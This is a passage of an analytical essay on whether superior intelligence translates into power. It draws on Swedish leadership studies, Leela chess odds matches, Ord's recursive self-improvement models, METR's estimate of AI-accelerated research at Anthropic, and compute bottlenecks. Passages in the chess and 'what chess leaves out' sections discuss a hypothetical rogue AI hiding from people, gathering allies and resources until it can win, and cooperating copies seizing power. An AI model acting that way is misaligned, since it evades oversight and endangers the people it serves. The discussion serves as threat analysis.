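| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Both scores rise at each higher level of politics, so intelligence seems to help people win office. Family advantage explains only a small part of this, since elected politicians' lead over their own brothers on the written test was 70% as large as their lead over the population. The results still give some support to Patel's remark about physicists, because doctors outscored members of parliament by one point, about half a standard deviation, and nearly equalled them in leadership. Neither score explains why the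 politicians, and not the doctors, were in parliament. Ambition, years of party work and voters' preferences, which the military did not test for, presumably explain more.

The study of earners covered only men in Sweden and looked only at cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out. The other two studies are also limited to Sweden, and their military test scores come only from men. Sweden is a stable democracy, and intelligence might matter more or less in a country where people take power by force.

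### Minds outside the human range

A believer in the Singularity can accept all of these results. The Swedish men differed by a few standard deviations at most, and nearly all the serious rivals for a top job were fairly clever, so small differences in cleverness could not decide much between them. Adams and colleagues calculated that in the selection of chief executives, one centimetre of height counted as much as 0.91 IQ points. Nobody would apply that figure to heights far outside the human range, and it may be just as unwise to extend the link between test scores and top jobs to a mind far more intelligent than any human's. This reply answers the objection, but it provides no evidence that such a mind would do better.

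Patel's point about groups may support the forecast more than it weakens it. A reader replying to Patel imagines an AI model far more capable than people, running as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate towards the same goals. The reader argues that humans need many different people to pursue a complex goal, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and supply its own workforce. Trevithick died poor while his country prospered, but if copies of an AI system shared one goal, it would not matter which copy made an invention and which profited from it.

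However, copies need computers to run on. The online essay *Intelligence as privilege escalation* borrows a distinction from a fantasy novel between inherent power, which is part of you, and granted power, which other people lend or give you. An AI system's skill is inherent, but its computers, bank accounts and network access are granted, at least at first. A group of a million copies has a great deal of inherent power but may have very little granted power.

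Patel accepts that AI could become very powerful, since he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", but he doubts that a single AI would gain that power by outthinking everybody. The difference matters because a firm that grows by trade depends on customers, suppliers and courts for much of its growth, and governments have time to tax or regulate it.

### Elo ratings

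Chess provides a cleaner test than careers do, because one can measure both the skill of the players and the material they start with. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

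Players with equal ratings expect half the points each. A player rated 400 higher expects 1 ÷ (1 + 1/10), or about 91%, of the points. An international master typically has a rating of about 2400, and a strong grandmaster about 2600.

The formula also works in reverse. If a player scores a share *s* of the points, the lead that would produce this result is *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives a suitable example. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project whose engine, Leela, uses a neural network to choose its moves. A version of Leela that starts without one of its rooks played 59 games of blitz, a fast form of chess, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Their average rating was 2714. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9:

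- Its score was 39 + 5.5 = 44.5 points out of 59, or 75.4%.
- The corresponding lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.754 ÷ 0.246), or about 195 points.
- Its performance rating was therefore 2714 + 195 = 2909.

This rating already accounts for the missing rook, so a human with an extra rook would need to be about that strong to break even against Leela in blitz.

### Engines that start without a piece

An earlier experiment suggested that material counts for much more. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, played Stockfish, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten.

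The amateur tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count of piece values, the amateur started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had traded off their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An advantage of two bishops produced roughly even results. With an advantage of one rook, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, partly because a rook sits in the corner for much of the game and does little until the board opens up.

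Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so even against a beginner it won't try a risky trap that a perfect player would see through. Developers instead trained the queen-odds version of Leela, another engine, against a model of strong but fallible human players. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get a chance of winning. Larry Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that the side with less material should avoid even trades, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

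Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, also reported three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 games in which it gave up its queen in return for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the outcome. Slower games include a match against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and the event in Jerusalem. In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move, and bullet is faster still.

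| What Leela gave up | Time for the human | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the top 50 | Won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Queen for a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | Drew the match |
| Knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
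| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

In blitz chess, the engine Leela's superior skill made up for starting without a knight or a rook against the best human players, but it stopped being enough at around a queen. Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, was the only player to win the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day. Several other grandmasters tried and didn't come close. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games of the challenge, after which Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. By the Elo formula, a player with a blitz rating of about 2580 should then have broken even, but some stronger players still lost.

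More time helped the humans a great deal. In Jerusalem they had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Its performance rating at rook odds fell from 2909 in blitz to 2321. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at this slow pace an international master rated 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated 2600 with an extra knight. Benjamin's match fits this estimate. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) shows him leading 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match.

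Even with an hour and a half to think, the humans had to play extremely well to win. In Jerusalem, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by computer analysis, and some lost with 90% or more. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until the human made one serious mistake.

Extra material is also worth more to stronger chess players. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, put the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master level. It is worth perhaps 600 points to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway. If the same is true outside chess, the value of people's advantages over a rogue AI system depends on how competently they use those advantages, and a large army with confused leaders could be worth much less than its size suggests.

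There is less evidence from Go, where the weaker player takes a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before play begins. One participant in the discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* wrote from experience that KataGo, a strong Go program, could play the world's best players evenly on ordinary hardware while giving them three or four stones. KataGo's main developer said in the same discussion that the program had received relatively little training for games against weaker players. In some of its practice games against itself, one side can search up to eight times as much as the other. The stronger side learns to steer towards positions where an opponent that searches less is likely to make mistakes, and the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. A program trained more heavily for handicap games might be able to give more stones.

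### What chess leaves out

Board games may understate the value of intelligence, because the rules fix which moves are allowed. A brilliant chess player can do no more with a knight than move it well, whereas a brilliant engineer might build something that makes the opponent's weapons useless. Extra intelligence is no help in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where any careful adult can draw against the best possible player. Skill can make more difference in chess, and more still in the real world.

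Games also hold back the faster mind, because an engine has to wait for its opponent to move. An AI system in the world could take a thousand actions while people decided on one, and it could choose when to act. titotal imagines people discovering a rogue AI early, when it still depends on them for electricity and all the world's armies can turn on it. Several readers replied that a clever AI would avoid this fight by hiding, making allies and gathering resources until it was strong enough to win. That plan is sensible, but it assumes the AI could hide from people and from other AI systems looking for it.

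However, games favour intelligence more than most real conflicts do. Both players can see the whole board, while in most real conflicts each side has to guess what the other has and wants. Some systems, such as the weather, also stay hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Fixed rules let an engine practise against itself as often as its developers like. Nobody can practise taking over the world economy that way, because no simulator reproduces how people would respond.

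When rules are fixed, the stronger side can't change them either, but people with authority can often respond to a clever move by making it illegal or pointless. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard, and one participant in the discussion suggested this could have ruined Britain's monetary system. Another answered that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth, and then issued notes that were harder to forge.

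The odds matches also ruled out the most obvious defence, since nobody could win Kaufman's prize with help from another engine. Outside such a contest, people facing a hostile AI could use their own AI systems, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent system under human control, with far more resources, might defeat a more intelligent one. How well this would work depends on whether people could trust those systems.

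Chess also gives each player complete control of their remaining pieces, even in a game that Leela starts without a rook. In Patel's account of power, most of the problem is getting people to do what you want, and an odds match leaves that out. An AI system that needed a bank's approval or a factory's workers would first have to persuade the people involved, and experiments on persuasion can test that ability more directly than chess can.

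## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Believers in the Singularity expect that an AI system in a weak position could improve its own abilities before dealing with banks, factories and governments. A chess engine doesn't improve during a match. When Leela gave up a knight or a rook and still won, it used the skill its developers had already given it. Improving itself first would work for an AI system only if I. J. Good was right that each system can help build a more capable successor, and if the gains do not run out early.

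### What one system gives the next

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several ways an AI system might help build its successor. It could design better chips, or better tools for making them. It could improve pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so that the next model arrives sooner or is more capable. It could fine-tune its own weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. It could also rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools.

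In each case a system does some research, its developers (or the system itself) use the results to build a successor, and the successor does the next round of research. For the gains to grow, the successor has to be better at AI research, not just at other tasks such as writing poetry. Its improvement also has to be large enough to offset the next improvement being harder to find.

Suppose the first system adds 10 points to its successor's score, the successor adds 5 points to the next system's, and each later gain is half the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many systems follow. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the one before, the score eventually passes any level. Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but not which of these two patterns it would follow.

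In a 1998 comment on Vinge's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest and most valuable improvements first, so later ones bring less. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls, because schools teach the most useful ideas early. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chips were also getting harder to design.

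Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection in a 2013 report for MIRI. He argued that what matters is the return on reinvested thought, meaning how much better a mind gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Hanson's engineers are a poor measure of this because only their tools improved, not their brains. A faster computer finished a simulation sooner, but the engineer took just as long to decide what to try next. If the engineers had been programs running on the new chips, every part of their work would have sped up.

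Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human brain within a few million years, apparently without needing stronger selection for each further gain. That suggests the returns on better brain designs did not fall sharply between apes and humans. But better brains did not help natural selection find the next mutation, so the example is evidence about how hard it is to improve brains by trial and error. It does not settle how hard it would be for a machine to improve itself.

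### The growth equation

Researchers often write the loop as an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* determines the shape of the growth. If *r* is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast, just as twice the money earns twice the interest at a fixed rate. If *r* is below 1, doubling the capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, and if *r* is above 1, it more than doubles it.

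The effect is easiest to see in the time each doubling takes. Under this equation, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next three take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | Growth in a straight line |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
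| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1 year | 8.5 months | Infinite after 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | Infinite after 4 years |

When *r* is above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the date at which the curve goes to infinity a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will become infinite. The usual view is that the equation might describe an enormous rise in capability before some factor it leaves out takes over.

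### Where *r* comes from

The exponent has a more concrete meaning in a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord shows how recent work on AI adapts it. In Jones's model, the speed of progress depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and on how far the technology has already come:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

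Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let *A* stand for how efficiently they use their chips. The amount of research labour is then the number of chips' worth of compute, *C*, multiplied by that efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when it is smaller.

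If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then *r* = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research labour, but some of that effort is duplicated, so research becomes only 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as productive. New ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies productivity by 2^(−0.4) = 0.76. Together these give 1.52 × 0.76, or about 1.15, so the next doubling comes 15% faster. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 and the third about 9.1.

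With β = 0.8 and everything else the same, *r* is 0.8. The second doubling takes 13.8 months and the third 15.8. The AI systems in both examples are equally good at research, so whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends only on how hard it is to find new ideas.

Hanson's objection is about β, since his engineers faced chips that were ever harder to design. Yudkowsky's reply is about *L*, which grows with *A* when the researchers are machines but not when they are people. Both points can be true, in which case the dispute is about which effect is larger.

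The equation also describes something narrower than Good had in mind. Because *A* is defined as efficiency, the loop produces more and more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as something of a lower bound because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Why the length of each loop matters

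The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, so that every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, AI development works in steps, because researchers have to finish training a model before it can help build its successor, and training can take months. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle the "generation time".

Feedback between a microphone and a speaker also builds in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for anyone to hear. In AI development, each step may last months or years, which changes which outcomes are mathematically possible.

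If every loop takes at least a month, then at most twelve loops fit into a year. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so the total after a year is finite too, however large each gain is. Ord turns this into a theorem. In a model with separate steps, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink towards zero quickly enough.
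- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Infinitely many loops of self-improvement can fit into a finite time only if the loops shorten quickly enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths still shrink towards zero, but the total has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many loops have taken place.

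Larger gains in capability can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord imagines a system whose capability multiplies by 2^A in each loop but whose generation time shrinks only as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the loop. It never reaches infinite capability in finite time. A second system adds only 1/*n* to its capability in each loop, but it does reach infinity in finite time because its generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01. An unbounded explosion therefore depends mainly on how short the loop can get.

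Ord thinks it very unlikely that the self-improvement loop can get arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but a better scaffold around an unchanged model soon stops helping. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and Ord considers this the default outcome if the gains grow fast enough.

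### Solomonoff's series, with and without a floor

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of an explosion driven by shorter loops. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every two years, and AI systems then take over their work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run on chips that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second doubling, six months for the third and three months for the fourth. The total is

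2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

and after four years computing speed is infinite. This is the growth equation with *r* = 2, which needs λ = 1 and β = 0, so that no effort goes to waste and ideas never get harder to find. But Ord points out that Moore's law has required more and more labour to keep going, so both assumptions are too generous.

If making a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, no doubling can take less time than that. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before, and every later one takes three months.

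| Time since the start | Speed with people only | Speed with AI and a three-month floor | Speed with AI and no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 2 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | 32 times | Infinite |
| 5 years | 4 times | 512 times | – |
| 10 years | 32 times | About 540 million times | – |

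With the floor, speed never becomes infinite, and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. But speed still rises sixteenfold every year, an increase that took human researchers eight years. After a decade, a plan based on the people-only column would underestimate speed by a factor of more than ten million.

If no doubling could take less than a year, speed would rise only 512-fold in ten years, about a millionth as much as with the three-month floor. Forecasters who disagree only about this floor can therefore expect very different outcomes.

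Ord describes a similar course for AI as a whole. Human researchers first produce exponential growth at their own pace. AI then shortens the loop, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the loop is about as short as it can get, growth becomes exponential again at machine speed and finally levels off as the systems approach some limit. He adds that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, society would have one year to adjust to a decade's worth of progress.

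### The trouble with measuring *r*

Measurements at one company cannot show whether an explosion is under way. In Ord's models, that depends on the whole future course of the self-improvement loop, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth at one stage. If monthly growth started at 10% and rose by ten percentage points each month, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a run to infinity.

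There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. Elo ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line, but Ord notes that the improvement could equally be called exponential, because a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Some scales can even reach infinity. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, even though it may still be unable to do anything outside the set.

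A growth curve can also steepen without feedback. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example using the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to account for a larger share of revenue. Capability scores for the whole industry could mislead in the same way, which is a good reason to look at trends within individual companies.

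### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

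The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, which places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty so that it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores over time in the earlier period and another in the later period, then divide the second slope by the first. A result of 1 means no change in pace, and 2 means scores are rising twice as fast.

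| Estimate | Speed since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range when METR varied its method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for why the result for all developers is lower. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, which would make the lower figure the misleading one.

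Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the data on public models alone have another possible explanation, which is that one model was a big step forward and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the recent unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contribution. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

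Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the gains will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. But METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were probably not looking for reasons to find one.

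In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes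 from METR's report that the company had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

AI capability grows partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods supply 60 of every 100 units of normal progress and compute supplies the other 40. To double progress to 200 units while compute still supplies 40, methods must supply 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's range for this increase is two to three times.

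Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour when experiments stay the same. Finding methods at two to three times the rate therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

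Cotra compares this to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. That would help a company more than hiring ten times as many people, because people on a larger staff get in each other's way. But the figure of ten follows from METR's factor of two and Cotra's assumptions, so it isn't separate evidence for the factor of two. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the same reasoning would give a much smaller number.

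The calculation also implies that AI has to speed up researchers more every year just to keep progress at its new pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows only at its usual rate. If the help from AI stopped growing, progress would slow down again. Cotra thinks progress is more likely to speed up further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's index can't be used to tell which is happening, because fitting two straight lines finds only one change of speed. A pace that doubled once and then held steady could produce the same ratio as one that is still climbing.

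### Google DeepMind's finding

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

A few weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which includes ordinary assistance as well as a loop that runs without people. It also links this help to more frequent launches, but a company can launch models more often by dividing the same yearly progress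 into smaller steps.

### How both could be right

AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find so quickly that a company needs twice as much research labour each year to keep its usual pace, and its staff grows by 40% a year. It can keep up only if AI makes each researcher about 1.4 times as productive after one year and twice as productive after two. Taking the AI away would slow the company badly, even though its capability index would show a straight line. Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report would then both be true, and Hanson's engineers would be in a similar position, with better tools but harder tasks.

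Automating some parts of the research, as Google DeepMind has done, may also do little to speed up the whole. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, because people have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and decide what they mean. Two companies with the same amount of AI-written code could therefore differ greatly in how much they speed up, depending on whether AI also helps with those other steps.

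Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different models, so the loop may not speed up at both companies at once. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from steady progress, and a company might not call it significant. METR's overall judgement of about two is harder to reconcile with a claim that nothing has changed across the industry, but Google DeepMind made its claim only about itself.

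METR's finding deserves more weight than Google DeepMind's, because METR is an outside group that saw a great deal of internal data, whereas Google DeepMind assessed itself. The gap between Anthropic's public and private figures in August is a reason to be wary of companies' own summaries. AI has therefore probably already sped up AI development at one leading company. There is much weaker evidence that this speed-up is self-sustaining, which would require *r* to stay above 1 as the easy ideas run out.

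Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would help show whether the loop is still getting shorter or has already reached a limit.

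## How chips, electricity and money limit gains in intelligence

In Ord's version of Jones's model, compute is used only to run AI researchers. A real AI company also needs compute to test the researchers' ideas, train the next model and serve the customers who help pay for the work. Other companies have to make the chips and supply the electricity, and investors have to finance both. If any of these inputs runs short, brilliant AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for it.

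### What AI research uses besides thought

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies several possible bottlenecks. Inference compute runs finished models, including those that do research. Experimental compute is used to test new ideas, while training the next model takes both training compute and data. Human labour can limit overall progress if AI can help with only some parts of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, adds that the supply chain could be the constraint, because of how quickly chips can be made or the electricity grid expanded.

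These inputs take very different amounts of time to increase. The times below are rough, and they vary a lot between countries and projects.

| Input | Typical time to get more of it |
|---|---|
| Computing time on chips that already exist | Hours to weeks, by renting it or taking it from another use |
| A newly trained leading model | Months |
| Chips from a factory with spare capacity | Several months |
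| A data centre | One to three years |
| A large power plant or grid connection | Several years |
| A new factory for advanced chips | Three to five years |
| Capital | Days to months, if investors are willing |

The quickest source of extra research compute is a company's own computers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. The company could in principle raise that share about eightfold without buying more chips. After that, it would have to divert compute from serving customers, outbid other companies for more, or wait for someone to build it.

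### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. For compute *C* and research labour *L*, a common choice is:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the amount of research done in a year, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses about σ% more compute per researcher. A large σ means the company can easily swap researchers for compute, or compute for researchers.

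Suppose *a* = 0.5, ρ = −1 and *C* = 1. The elasticity is then 0.5, and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1):

- With 1 unit of labour, Y = 1.
- With 10 units, Y = 20/11, or about 1.8.
- With 100 units, Y = 200/101, or about 1.98.
- With unlimited labour, Y gets ever closer to 2 but never exceeds it.

An infinite supply of researchers would therefore only double the output of research, because each of them would have almost no compute to work with. The same is true in reverse, since unlimited compute with one unit of labour also gives an output of 2. Other values of ρ give very different results:

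| ρ | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −9 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The row for ρ = 0 gives the formula's limit as ρ approaches zero. This is the square-root rule that Cotra used to work out how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps output, but the cap may be high. At an elasticity of 0.8, unlimited labour still multiplies research sixteenfold. To rule out a large speed-up, a sceptic therefore has to show that the elasticity is well below 1, or that compute has most of the weight in the formula.

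The ceiling applies to the speed of research, not to intelligence. At Y = 2, a company makes discoveries twice as fast as before and continues at that pace, so its models keep improving.

AI researchers also run on compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running researchers and running experiments. Suppose it has one unit of compute, and ρ is −1 as before. If one unit can run one unit of research labour, the best split is half and half, and output is 0.5. Now suppose better algorithms let the same chips run 100 times as many AI researchers. The best split then gives the researchers 9% of the chips and leaves 91% for experiments. Output rises to 1.65, so research is only 3.3 times as fast.

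*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates a smaller loss of the same kind. It estimates that AI makes engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

### Two estimates that disagree

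Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the elasticity means for self-improvement and then tried to measure it. They assumed that AI could fully replace human researchers and that a company's stock of chips stayed fixed. Their model can be written in the terms of Jones's equation, where λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up over time if the exponent *r* is above 1, and in the long run *r* depends on the elasticity:

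| Elasticity | Long-run value of *r* | With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 | If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 10.4 months |
| Exactly 1 | 1 + (1−a)λ − β | 0.9 | 12.9 months |
| Below 1 | 1 − β | 0.6 | 15.8 months |

Ord's model gives the result in the top row. In the bottom row, extra AI labour eventually stops mattering, and an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If it were true, a constant number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion.

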